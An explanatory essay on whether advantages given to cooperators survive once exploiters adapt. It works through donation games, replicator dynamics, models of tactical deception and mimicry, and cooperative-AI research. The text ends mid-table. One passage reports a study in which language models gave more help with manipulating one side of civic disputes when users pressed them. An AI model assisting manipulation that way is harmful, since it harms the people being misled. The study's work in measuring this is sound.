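# Do advantages for cooperators last once exploiters adapt?

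## The question and the ideas it needs

Suppose an online marketplace has honest traders, who ship the goods once the buyer has paid, and fraudsters, who take the money and ship nothing. The marketplace gives its honest traders a better fraud detector, which scores each new trading partner on signs such as the age of the account and the wording of its messages. In the first month, honest traders turn away most of the fraudsters and earn higher profits. But the fraudsters can see which accounts the honest traders refuse, so they buy old accounts and copy the wording of honest sellers. After a year, most of them get past the detector.

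Whether the detector helped honest trade depends on when one measures its effect. The same problem arises with any ability that seems to favour cooperators over exploiters, such as spotting lies, proving one's identity or making binding promises. Game theorists have met it in models of deception, biologists in birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and security researchers in nearly every defence that attackers can study. It now also matters for AI agents that bargain and trade with one another.

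A *cooperator* is an agent (a person, firm, animal or program) that gives something up to benefit a partner, usually on condition that the partner does the same. An *exploiter* is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without giving anything up in return. A *capability* is anything that expands what an agent can do, including tools and institutions it can use, such as the fraud detector. A capability has an *asymmetric benefit* when it helps cooperators more than exploiters, even if exploiters also gain something, as when a fraudster uses the detector to avoid other fraudsters. A *counter-adaptation* is a change in exploiters' behaviour or abilities that reduces the cooperators' advantage, such as the fraudsters' use of old accounts.

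### The donation game

The simplest model of the marketplace is the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the partner *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*; exploiting costs nothing and gives nothing. With a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, the numbers used from here on, a player earns the following:

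| | Partner cooperates | Partner exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | *b* − *c* = 1 | −*c* = −0.5 |
| **Player exploits** | *b* = 1.5 | 0 |

Exploiting earns a player 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does: 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against another exploiter. So two players who each pursue their own interest get 0, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) treats this temptation as what drives a whole population towards behaviour that benefits each member individually but leaves everyone worse off.

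With these numbers, *b* − *c* equals 1, so the average payoff in a population equals the fraction of moves that are cooperative. An average of 0.7, for example, means 70% cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses the general form of this fact to interpret its simulation results as percentages of cooperation. The paper also notes that the game gets harder as the cost approaches the benefit, until at *c* = *b* no strategy, however long its memory, can make cooperation a best reply. Here the cost is only a third of the benefit, so if cooperation fails, it is not because the game makes cooperation impossible.

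### Equilibrium, stability and change

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by switching alone. The donation game has exactly one, in which both players exploit. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 1.5 by switching to exploitation.

Nash equilibrium is a little too weak an idea for populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example. Two players earn 2 each if both pick the first option, and 1 each in every other case. Everyone picking the second option is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still earns 1. But a population won't necessarily stay there, because a few newcomers who pick the first option earn as much as everyone else when they meet the majority. When they meet each other they earn 2, so they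 start to take over.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stronger notion in 1973, the *evolutionarily stable strategy*. Write $\pi(s \mid t)$ for the payoff of strategy $s$ against strategy $t$. Then $s$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $t$, either

$$\pi(s \mid s) > \pi(t \mid s),$$

or the two are equal and $\pi(s \mid t) > \pi(t \mid t)$. In words, a newcomer does worse against the established strategy, or else ties with it and then does worse against its own kind. A population that plays such a strategy can repel any sufficiently small group of invaders. Exploiting passes easily in the donation game, because an exploiter earns 0 against exploiters and a lone cooperator earns −0.5.

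Two limits of this definition matter for the marketplace. First, some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy. A population in such a game may never settle into a fixed state, so *long-run equilibrium* here means the state, or the repeating cycle, that a population settles into after both sides have adapted. Second, "every other strategy" covers only the strategies in the model. If the model includes fraudsters with new accounts but not fraudsters who buy old ones, a population of honest traders with detectors may be stable in the model and still be invaded by fraudsters who buy old accounts.

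Stability leaves open how a population gets anywhere. For that the usual tool is *replicator dynamics*, a model in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators, $f_C$ and $f_E$ the average payoffs of cooperators and exploiters, and $\bar f$ the average over everyone. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(f_C - \bar f) = x(1-x)(f_C - f_E).$$

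The last bracket is the *payoff gap*, the average payoff of cooperators minus that of exploiters at a given moment. Cooperators spread when it is positive and decline when it is negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a version divided by the average payoff, which changes the speed but not the direction. The process doesn't require genes. It can also occur among traders who copy whatever earns their neighbours the most money, and the encyclopedia explicitly allows for change in beliefs and norms.

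If players meet at random, a cooperator in the donation game earns $1.5x - 0.5$ on average and an exploiter earns $1.5x$, so the exploiter always earns 0.5 more, whatever the mix of players. If 90% of the population cooperates at the start, then under the equation their share falls to half after about 4.4 units of time and to 10% after about 8.8. The average payoff falls with it, from 0.9 to 0.1. Exploiters' own earnings also fall, from 1.35 to 0.15, because they have fewer cooperators to exploit.

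That constant gap is unusual. A strategy's success usually depends on how common it is, which is called *frequency dependence*. According to the encyclopedia, the idea goes back to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. When females outnumber males, males leave more descendants on average, so parents of sons do better until the surplus is gone. The fraud detector introduces frequency dependence into the donation game too.

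### Where the question comes from

AI research on capabilities that help cooperators more than exploiters has a fairly definite starting point in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). In it, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They grouped the capabilities it would need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, but conceded that much of this is also useful for coercion, by which they meant getting something from another through threats or force. For example, knowing what a partner wants and fears helps blackmailers as well as negotiators, and an agent that can commit to promises can also commit to threats.

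They asked whether some capabilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation. Their candidates included cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because a listener can ignore it. They also listed trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify an observation, and norms against lying. For commitment, they suggested that multilateral devices such as legal contracts might favour cooperation more than one-sided devices do. They put all this tentatively, phrasing the last suggestion as a question, and gave very little argument for most of the candidates.

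Unlike a coercer, the exploiter in the donation game threatens nobody. But reputation systems, mediators, verification and norms against lying work mainly by making deception harder, and the fraudster uses deception to get a cooperator to pay. Those candidates therefore apply fairly well to the marketplace. The point about contracts applies less well because it concerned threats.

Dafoe and colleagues also offered a baseline, the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". According to it, large and widely distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare on net. They gave three arguments:

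- The first effect of more cooperation is, by definition, a gain for those who cooperate. Harm to outsiders comes in only as a second-order effect, and when the gains are broad it will plausibly be smaller.
- Mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out.
- Larger cooperative structures have on the whole done better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones, from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to states.

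The first argument is close to a truism about the moment of adoption, but it treats the fraudsters' next move as a second-order effect, and the dispute is about that move. The historical argument covers the long run but draws on survivors. A cooperative arrangement that parasites destroyed early on would be unlikely to appear in a list of the great transitions of life and culture. Even a long record of growing cooperation would not show which capability caused it. These problems don't refute the hypothesis, which its proposers described as depending on the social context and the kind of competence gained. But they make the hypothesis little help in judging a single item on the list, such as reputation systems, once exploiters have had time to study that item.

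They also said that cooperation can harm people who aren't part of it, as when firms fix prices or criminals rate one another on hidden markets. The payoff gap measures who does better within the model's population and leaves out everyone else, so a capability can pass every test of lasting advantage and still be undesirable for the world as a whole.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave a seminar in 2022, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area. They argued that the Foundation should favour skills that robustly raise social welfare over skills that are dangerously dual-use, meaning about as useful for harm as for help. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence. They added that nobody can know whether such progress is happening without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and presented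 early work towards one.

It is difficult to decide what "robustly" should cover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's account of differential progress looks for capabilities that raise welfare "in a wide range of environments". A capability could do so in many environments and still fail in the one its own success creates, unless the environments considered include exploiters who have already learned to get round it. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for grant proposals, invites work on whether a capability is net positive in general or in specific settings, but it doesn't mention time either. Its teaching material on *Back-fire Risks* uses the example of seat belts and fast cars to explain why the order of inventions matters, and says that what this means for cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". A later funding call, the foundation's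 *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, comes closer to addressing adaptation because it asks for stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that AI agents use with one another.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give adaptation far more attention in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report for the same Foundation. They describe agents that take turns exploiting each other's weaknesses, so that each has to fix its own and both become more capable. They warn that a static notion of equilibrium can mislead when every party keeps learning, because the result may be a cycle or something less orderly. One of their examples fits the fraud detector well. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best policy. Yet when automated bidders learn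 against one another in such auctions, their bids can fail to settle at what the goods are worth to them, so the rule no longer secures honest bidding.

The same report also discusses differential progress in a separate chapter on commitment and trust. Hammond and colleagues favour reputation systems there, though they grant that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats. They are optimistic because doing so burdens the agent and invites later punishment. This is sensible, but it covers only the deterrents to abuse when the system first opens. They do not connect it with their own account of agents that keep learning, so it remains unclear whether reputation still favours cooperators after a few rounds of learning.

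### Two standards

Suppose the detector recognises an exploiter with probability $q$ and never mistakes a cooperator for one. A cooperator who recognises an exploiter walks away, and both earn nothing. The payoff gap then works out as

$$f_C - f_E = q\,(0.5 + x) - 0.5.$$

With no detector, $q$ is zero and the gap is −0.5, as before. If half the traders are honest and the new detector catches 80% of fraudsters, the gap rises to +0.3, and honest traders take over the marketplace under replicator dynamics. This result is frequency dependent: if fewer than one trader in eight were honest, the same detector would not be enough, because honest traders would meet one another too rarely. Then the fraudsters learn, and the detector catches only 20% of them. With half the traders honest, the gap is −0.3. It is negative at every other mix too, so honest traders die out, though more slowly than they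 would with no detector.

One standard judges the capability by its *effect at first deployment*, meaning how far it moves the payoff gap while the exploiters' methods stay fixed. Most measurement uses this standard because it is feasible. For example, in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) report a pilot study of language models that they describe as differential progress in miniature. They asked seven models to help one side in ten invented civic disputes. When the user pressed for sharper framing and fewer caveats, the models' scores for enabling manipulation rose by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. Adding a short instruction to preserve opposing concerns lowered the score of one model, GPT-5.4, from 2.1 to 1.3. But the user's wording stayed the same after the instruction was added, so the study did not test whether a manipulator who had seen the instruction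 could get around it.

The other standard judges the capability by its *effect after adaptation*, meaning its effect in the long-run equilibrium reached once exploiters have responded and cooperators have responded to them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, come closest to stating this standard, though their subject is the deployment of AI systems in general. They call an evaluation static if the test situations stay the same whatever the system under test does, and dynamic if the other agents in the test change their behaviour in response to it. They want dynamic evaluation, and acknowledge that it requires the tester to choose how the other agents learn, how many layers of mutual second-guessing to include, and which kind of equilibrium the score should reflect.

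They also remark that a society may never reach its equilibrium, which itself keeps changing. This is as much a reason to doubt the second standard as to use it. The *transient*, the period between the arrival of a capability and the long-run equilibrium, may last a month or outlast everyone who trades in the marketplace, and the honest traders keep what they earn during it. The detector in the example is a clear success by the first standard, but by the second it changes nothing about where the marketplace ends up.

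## Measuring a lasting advantage: a model of deceivers and conditional cooperators

The payoff gap between honest traders and fraudsters determines whether honest traders gain or lose ground, so it is a good measure of the fraud detector at launch. It fails once the fraudsters have adapted and the marketplace has settled, because the gap is then zero wherever both groups survive, however good or bad the detector is.

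Two other quantities don't have this problem. *Cooperators' share* is the fraction of the population that cooperates. *Average welfare* is the average payoff of everyone in the population, exploiters included, after subtracting any payoff they give up to detect, deceive or punish one another. In the plain donation game, these two quantities rise and fall together. Once agents give up payoff in these ways, the two can move in opposite directions.

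### When more cooperation means less welfare

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compared peer punishment with peer reward in a prisoner's dilemma. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate. A punisher then gives up 1 unit of payoff to lower the payoff of a partner who defected, while a rewarder gives up 1 unit to raise the payoff of a partner who cooperated. They calculated each strategy's long-run frequency in a population of 50 whose members tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Punishment usually produced more cooperation but lower welfare than reward. Welfare typically fell when each unit a punisher gave up took more from the defector.

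They found a similar conflict when an outside institution pays for the incentives. If cooperators receive only 0.7 for every 1 that the institution spends on rewards, welfare is highest at a moderate reward, with about half the population cooperating. Larger rewards would increase cooperation further, but the added cost would exceed the benefit.

Part of reward's lead over punishment comes from the set-up. When a reward is worth more to the recipient than what the giver gives up, two rewarders who meet both gain just by rewarding each other, so the reward is a second donation game. Punishment produces no such gain. The finding that stronger punishment can lower welfare doesn't depend on that comparison, and it's the one that matters for the marketplace, where honest traders could spend more on chasing fraudsters than the fraudsters took.

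In living populations, too, a larger share of cooperators does not always mean greater welfare. Some strains of yeast secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars that nearby cells can eat. Other strains, the "cheats", secrete none and live partly on the sugars released by their neighbours' enzyme. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, grew the two together on agar plates and found that populations containing both grew largest. Their explanation is that a population made up only of producers releases glucose in a burst, and yeast cells use glucose wastefully when it is plentiful. The producers also keep making the enzyme after the sucrose has run out. In well-shaken flasks, where all cells share the sugar more equally, they found no such benefit from the cheats.

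They also questioned whether making invertase still counts as cooperation once more of it hurts everyone. That doubt is fair. The case is probably unusual, but it means that a count of cooperators can't be used as a measure of welfare without a check.

### Why the payoff gap closes

At a rest point of replicator dynamics, where no strategy's share is changing, every strategy still present must earn the population average. So if cooperators and exploiters are both present, the payoff gap between them is zero. This holds for any game and any number of strategies. *Public information sharing during public health emergencies* (2026) models people who share credible information, share opportunistically or stay silent. It sets the three groups' payoffs equal and solves for the shares at which all three could coexist.

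The reason is frequency dependence, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) describe as a feedback loop between strategies' payoffs and their shares. If honest traders get a better detector and start to earn more than fraudsters, their share grows. Each remaining fraudster then meets more honest traders, and fraud becomes more profitable again. Either the two payoffs meet or one side dies out. If the fraudsters die out, a large gap between what honest traders earn and what a new fraudster would earn means that fraud won't easily return.

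The replicator equation can also be written in terms of the odds of cooperators to exploiters:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = f_C - f_E.$$

So the payoff gap, added up over time, equals the change in the logarithm of these odds. If the population keeps cycling back to the same mix, the gap must average zero over each cycle. A gap that opens and then closes leaves cooperators with a different share of the population.

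The yeast experiments provide a real example of a lasting advantage with no payoff gap. By comparing cultures that started from different mixtures, MacLean and colleagues estimated the share of producers at which producers and non-producers would grow equally fast. It was about 38% in well-mixed cultures and about 46% in poorly mixed ones, where producers keep more of the sugar they release. Clumping therefore raises the producers' estimated share by about eight percentage points, even though the two types grow equally fast at both points. These estimates come from fitted curves, and nobody observed the populations settling at those shares. However, *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that a similar experiment by Gore and colleagues did end in most cases with cooperators and cheaters coexisting.

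The equality depends on the game being the only thing that makes one type grow faster than another. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, point out that replicator dynamics assumes this. If types also differ in how fast they grow on their own, their total growth is equal at a mixed rest point, but their payoffs from the game need not be. Honest traders with a profitable shop elsewhere could survive in the marketplace indefinitely while earning less from it than the fraudsters do. Someone who looked only at marketplace earnings would find a permanent gap in the fraudsters' favour, and would be wrong to conclude that honest traders were disappearing.

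### McNally and Jackson's model

The simplest form of the marketplace example has only one kind of fraudster, who gets caught or doesn't. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) split exploiters into those who hide what they are and those who don't. The two zoologists wanted to explain why primates deceive one another. *Tactical deception* means misleading another individual about the state of the world by adjusting one's behaviour to the situation. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* retells an anecdote about a young baboon near adults with food that gave distress calls although nobody had attacked it. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that heard a rival approach from behind and rearranged its face to get rid of its fear grin before turning round.

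There are three strategies in the model:

- *Conditional cooperators* try to cooperate only with other cooperators.
- *Honest defectors* never cooperate and make no secret of it.
- *Tactical deceivers* never cooperate either, but pay a cost *d* to conceal this, for instance by lying about their past or by cheating only when nobody is looking. (Copying the signals that cooperators use to recognise one another is a related trick.)

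Conditional cooperators make mistakes, and sometimes they know nothing yet about a partner. As a result they cooperate with honest defectors in a fraction *s* of their interactions. Against a deceiver they face an extra problem: with probability *q* the deception works and they cooperate. (In the simple detector example, *q* stood for the chance of catching an exploiter. From here on it stands for the success of deception.) If the deception fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, they treat the deceiver like any known defector and still cooperate with probability *s*. A deceiver therefore obtains cooperation in a fraction

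$$h = q + (1-q)s = q + s - qs$$

of its meetings with cooperators. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors. The average payoffs per round are

$$f_C = (b-c)\,x - c\,h\,y - c\,s\,z,$$
$$f_D = b\,h\,x - d,$$
$$f_H = b\,s\,x.$$

Cooperators gain *b* − *c* from each other and lose *c* whenever they help an exploiter of either kind. Deceivers collect *b* more often than honest defectors do, but they lose *d* in every round, even when they meet other exploiters and have nobody to deceive.

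McNally and Jackson restrict the model to cases where *b* − *c* is larger than *sb*, so that a population of cooperators can keep out honest defectors, and where deceiving costs less than cooperating. They use the benefit of 1.5 and the cost of 0.5 from the donation game above, usually with *s* = 0.2, which corresponds to the earlier detector that catches 80% of fraudsters. Without deceivers, cooperators therefore take over if their share of the population is above the same threshold of one eighth and die out if it is below, so even a temporary boost past the threshold could have permanent effects.

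### What happens when deception always works equally well

Suppose first that *q* is constant and that deception lowers a deceiver's payoff by *d* = 0.1. At *q* = 0.8, a single deceiver among cooperators obtains cooperation in 84% of its interactions and earns 1.16, whereas the cooperators earn 1. Deceivers spread until no cooperators remain. Each deceiver then earns −0.1, because deception still lowers its payoff but there are no cooperators left to deceive. A single honest defector earns 0, so honest defectors spread and replace the deceivers. The average payoff has gone from 1 to −0.1 to 0. The final population contains no deceivers, even though deception destroyed cooperation.

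At *q* = 0.5, a lone deceiver obtains cooperation 60% of the time and earns only 0.8, so it can't invade a population of cooperators. Honest defection is still stable too, as it was without deceivers. The line between the two outcomes lies at *q* = 2/3 with these numbers. In general, deceivers can invade if

$$b\,(q+s-qs) - d > b - c.$$

In this model, a lasting advantage is all or nothing. A detector that lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.5 before any deceiver arrives protects the whole population, and a counter-adaptation that pushes *q* back above two thirds removes that protection. McNally and Jackson show that no stable mixture of cooperators and deceivers exists in either case, because deception is no less advantageous when deceivers are common. This result poorly describes primates or marketplaces, where cooperators and deceivers clearly coexist.

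### What happens when cooperators learn from experience

The model can produce coexistence if *q* falls as deceivers become common. Cooperators who meet many deceivers would learn to spot them, and those who almost never meet one would have little practice. The simplest version is *q* = 1 − *y*, where *y* is the share of deceivers. A very rare deceiver then almost always succeeds. It earns *b* − *d*, more than the cooperators' *b* − *c*, so deceivers can always enter the population.

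Cooperators can also increase when rare. A lone cooperator among deceivers earns −*cs* while the deceivers earn −*d*, so the cooperator does better if *cs* is smaller than *d*. (The published article prints this inequality backwards, but the version here follows from the payoffs.) Because both types can increase when rare, the population can settle at a stable mixture of the two.

The mixture isn't guaranteed. Deceivers become more common at the rest point when cooperation is costly relative to its benefit and when deception is cheap, and they can become too common for their own good. Honest defectors can't invade as long as

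$$b\,(1-s)\,x^2 > d,$$

where *x* is the cooperators' share in the mixture. Suppose the benefit of cooperation were 1.1 instead of 1.5. Cooperators would then make up only a sixth of the mixture, too few for a disguise to pay for itself. Honest defectors would invade and cooperation would collapse.

### A better detector, before and after selection

What does better detection achieve in such a mixture? The numbers that follow are a calculation on McNally and Jackson's model, and don't appear in their article. Keep *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, and let *q* = *kx*, where *k* measures the quality of the deceivers' disguise relative to the cooperators' detection. Without honest defectors, *k* = 1 is the original assumption, and a lower *k* means better detection. The payoff gap between cooperators and deceivers works out as

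$$f_C - f_D = 0.4\,x\,(2 - k - 2kx),$$

which is zero when *x* = 1/*k* − 1/2. Below that share cooperators gain ground and above it they lose ground, so the mixture is stable.

| Situation | Cooperators' share | Cooperators earn | Deceivers earn | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*k* = 1) | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Better detection (*k* = 0.8), at first | 50% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
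| Better detection, after selection | 75% | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Deceivers restore *k* = 1 at no cost | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Deceivers restore *k* = 1, raising *d* to 0.1625 | 62.5% | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 |

At first the better detector opens a payoff gap of 0.08, but average welfare falls slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. Each time a cooperator refuses a deceiver, the cooperator saves 0.5 and the deceiver loses 1.5, and average welfare includes both changes. An evaluator who measured welfare in the first month would conclude that the detector was harmful.

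Selection then raises cooperators' share to 75%, nearly doubles everyone's payoff and closes the gap. An evaluator who measured only the gap at this point would conclude that the detector had achieved nothing. The surviving deceivers now earn 0.665, much more than before the improvement, because there are many more cooperators to exploit. Deception worked half the time at the starting point and 40% of the time just after the improvement, but it works 60% of the time at the new rest point, because deceivers have become rare and cooperators have less practice at spotting them. The detector's catch rate would therefore mislead the evaluator too.

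The payoff gap adds up to ln 3, or about 1.1, over the whole transient, because the odds of cooperators to deceivers rise from 1:1 to 3:1. This total is slightly more than a cooperator gains from one round of mutual cooperation, and it doesn't depend on how fast the population reaches 3:1. The rest of the benefit goes to cooperators and deceivers alike.

If deceivers can respond by restoring *k* to 1 at no extra cost, the population returns to where it started, and the only lasting gain is what people earned in the meantime. If the better disguise raises the cost of deceiving from 0.1 to 0.1625, cooperators fall to 62.5%, keeping half of the share they had gained. Individual deceivers still have a reason to upgrade. With cooperators at 75%, a deceiver who upgrades earns about 0.74 instead of 0.665, and with cooperators at 62.5%, one who went back to the old disguise would drop from 0.494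 to 0.4625. If the upgrade added more than 0.135 to the cost, the first deceiver to adopt it would earn less than with the old disguise, and cooperators would stay at 75%.

If detection improves enough to lower *k* to two thirds or below, deceivers die out and everyone earns 1.

With *d* equal to *cs*, a lone cooperator among deceivers only breaks even, though a small group already does better than the deceivers around it. The cost of 0.1625 is arbitrary and happens to give a round share. With other values, adaptation by the deceivers still removes the advantage completely if adapting has no cost, and leaves some of it if adapting has a continuing cost.

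### How far the result depends on the model

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) also supports this emphasis on the cost of deception. In its model, agents evolve both their preferences and their level of sophistication. Greater sophistication has a higher cost, but more sophisticated agents have some probability of completely deceiving less sophisticated ones. Here too, all types in a stable population earn the same payoff. The effective cost of deception is the lowest ratio, across sophistication levels, of the cost of the extra sophistication to the probability that it lets an agent deceive the least sophisticated type. Under mild conditions, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than this effective cost.

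In the donation game, an agent who deviates from mutual cooperation gains 0.5. If deceiving lowers its payoff by 0.1, cooperation is safe only if deception succeeds less than a fifth of the time. In the constant-*q* version of McNally and Jackson's model, cooperation is safe even if deception succeeds up to two thirds of the time. The difference probably comes from what happens after a failed deception. A tactical deceiver never cooperates, so it loses the benefits of cooperation whenever cooperators detect it. The stricter condition applies to a deceiver who cooperates when deception fails. Human fraudsters often do this, so the two-thirds figure looks optimistic.

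Heller and Mohlin also find that essentially only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable, which seems to rule out a lasting mixture of cooperators and deceivers. But their argument relies on newcomers who recognise one another and cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as before. Tactical deceivers can't do this, and when two of them meet, each loses *d* and gains nothing. If deceivers learned to recognise and help one another, the 50% mixture in the table would no longer be safe. Whether real deceivers can do so is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between baboons and organised criminals.

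Raising the detection rate does not always help cooperators when agents interact only with their neighbours. *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) places conditional cooperators, deceivers and undisguised defectors on a grid, where each player interacts with four neighbours and tends to copy successful ones. In this version the disguise always works, and the detection rate applies only to undisguised defectors. Over part of the range, raising that rate left the cooperators' share almost unchanged, because deceivers replaced the undisguised defectors. In some cases with a strong temptation to defect, an intermediate detection rate produced a population of cooperators only, while a higher detection rate allowed deceivers to return.

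They also found that deceivers could become more common as the cost of deception rose. On the grid, cooperators displace undisguised defectors, undisguised defectors displace deceivers (who carry the extra cost), and deceivers displace cooperators. Raising the cost of deception at first hurts the undisguised defectors most, because it leaves them fewer deceivers to displace, and their decline benefits the deceivers. A higher cost reduces deception only after the undisguised defectors have died out, and a high enough cost eliminates it. The worked example's lesson about costly disguises therefore holds for large, well-mixed populations, but on a network, too small an increase in *d* can make deceivers more common.

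When three strategies displace one another in a circle, a population may never settle. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulated 900 agents who deceive, tell the truth without checking others, or tell the truth and investigate others at a cost. Deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators because they avoid the cost of checking. At intermediate costs of deception, the population kept cycling on every network they show. One player's gain is always the other's loss in this game, so average welfare is zero throughout the cycle, and the only useful measure is each strategy's share of the population, averaged over a long period.

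The model then adds agents who never change strategy. On a square grid, when 13% of the population were committed truth-tellers, deceivers made up about 85% of the rest, because the committed truth-tellers were easy victims. When 29% were committed investigators, truth-tellers made up 66% of the rest. A capability that only makes some agents more honest could increase deception among everyone else.

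Song and colleagues also report that a penalty for exposed deceivers changes the cycle without ending it. But with the payoffs as printed and the values they used, increasing the "penalty" reduces what a deceiver loses to an investigator, from 0.15 with no penalty to 0.03 at the highest setting they show. It is therefore unsurprising that the penalty failed to help truth-tellers, and the result is weak evidence about penalties that make deceivers lose more.

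### The test on primates

McNally and Jackson tested one prediction of their model against data on 24 primate species. If cooperators and deceivers coexist wherever conditional cooperation occurs, a species that cooperates in more ways should have more opportunities for deception, and observers should see more of it. McNally and Jackson scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. For deception, they used Byrne and Whiten's 1990 catalogue of reports by primate researchers and added later published reports. Their regression controlled for relative neocortex size, how much each species had been studied, and how closely the species are related.

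More cooperative species deceived more. In free-ranging animals, each extra point of cooperativeness was associated with an increase of 0.96 in log(deception rate + 1), with a standard error of 0.34. With captive animals included, the estimate was 0.72, with a standard error of 0.23. Using absolute neocortex volume instead of relative neocortex size changed little. Neither measure had a significant effect of its own, although earlier work had linked deception to neocortex size.

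With 24 species the uncertainty is large, and the free-ranging estimate is compatible with values from about 0.25 to 1.7. The data are a bigger weakness. As McNally and Jackson stress, the records of deception are almost all anecdotes, open to observer bias, and scoring each form of cooperation as present or absent is crude. They call the result initial support for their hypothesis rather than an authoritative test. A species in which individuals depend heavily on one another might also have more occasions both to cooperate and to deceive, without one causing the other. And the comparison across species tests only whether cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers. It includes no record of how deceivers responded after cooperators became better at detecting them.

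## When exploiters copy the signals of cooperators

The tactical deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model hide what they do. A *mimic* copies the signal that cooperators use to recognise one another, like a fraudster who puts a forged "verified seller" badge on a shop page. Much of the theory of mimicry starts from a model called the secret handshake.

### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson introduced the model in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Applied to the donation game, it starts with a population in which everyone exploits and earns 0. A few newcomers then send a signal before each game, such as an odd phrase in the first message. They cooperate with anyone who sends the same phrase and exploit everyone else. The original exploiters don't use the phrase and ignore it when others do.

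Handshakers earn 0 against the old exploiters, like everyone else, and 1 against each other. If they make up 2% of the population, they average 0.02 while the exploiters still average 0, so they spread until everyone cooperates. A detector that caught 80% of fraudsters needed at least one honest trader in eight to get started. The handshake has no such minimum because it works like a detector that catches every exploiter. The handshakers' payoff advantage equals their share of the population, so it is always positive but tiny at first. Under replicator dynamics, they need about 103 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, and fewer than 6 more to reach 99%.

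Then a mimic arrives that sends the phrase but exploits anyway. It earns 1.5 from every handshaker, while the handshakers earn 1 from each other. They can't tell the mimic from another handshaker, so they are back in the plain donation game, where exploiting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating. The handshakers' share falls from 99% to 1% in about 18 units of time, a sixth of the time they took to spread. This is why Robson concluded that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a population can reach the better outcome only temporarily.

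The handshake's benefit is permanent in a game where nobody gains by faking it. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. A population stuck on the second option is stable, but agents who use the handshake can take over by playing the second option with strangers and the first with each other. An agent who copies their signal and then chooses the second option gets 0 instead of 2, so copying the signal is profitable only for agents who also copy the behaviour.

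### From one handshake to the next

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, pointed out that mimics who have taken over a population know only the old signal. A group with a new signal can displace them, just as the first handshakers displaced the original exploiters. New mimics then copy that signal too, so the population cycles between cooperation and exploitation.

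An earlier version of *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001) found that cooperation occurs half the time in the limit as mutation becomes rare, where a mutation means that an agent tries a strategy nobody is using. When mutations are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time waiting for the next newcomer, so the speed of each takeover hardly matters. Cooperation would then occur half the time if mimics and new handshakes took equally long to arrive and establish themselves. These waits could easily differ, because the first mimic benefits at once from the cooperators around it, whereas the first user of a new handshake has nobody to exchange it with. The published version makes the weaker claim that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time, which could be 5% as well as 50%.

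Robson's signal is free to send, but Wiseman and Yilankaya's has a cost. Heller and Mohlin (2018) explain in *Observations on Cooperation* that a small cost keeps signals unused, and so available for a handshake, because nobody sends a costly signal without a reason. If there are only a few possible signals and all are free, exploiters may already be sending every one of them.

The cost also clears away a spoiled signal. Suppose that sending the phrase costs 0.01 and checking whether a partner has sent it costs another 0.01. These costs are only for illustration, but the sequence of invasions is the one Heller and Mohlin describe:

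| Current population | Each member earns | Newcomers | Each newcomer earns |
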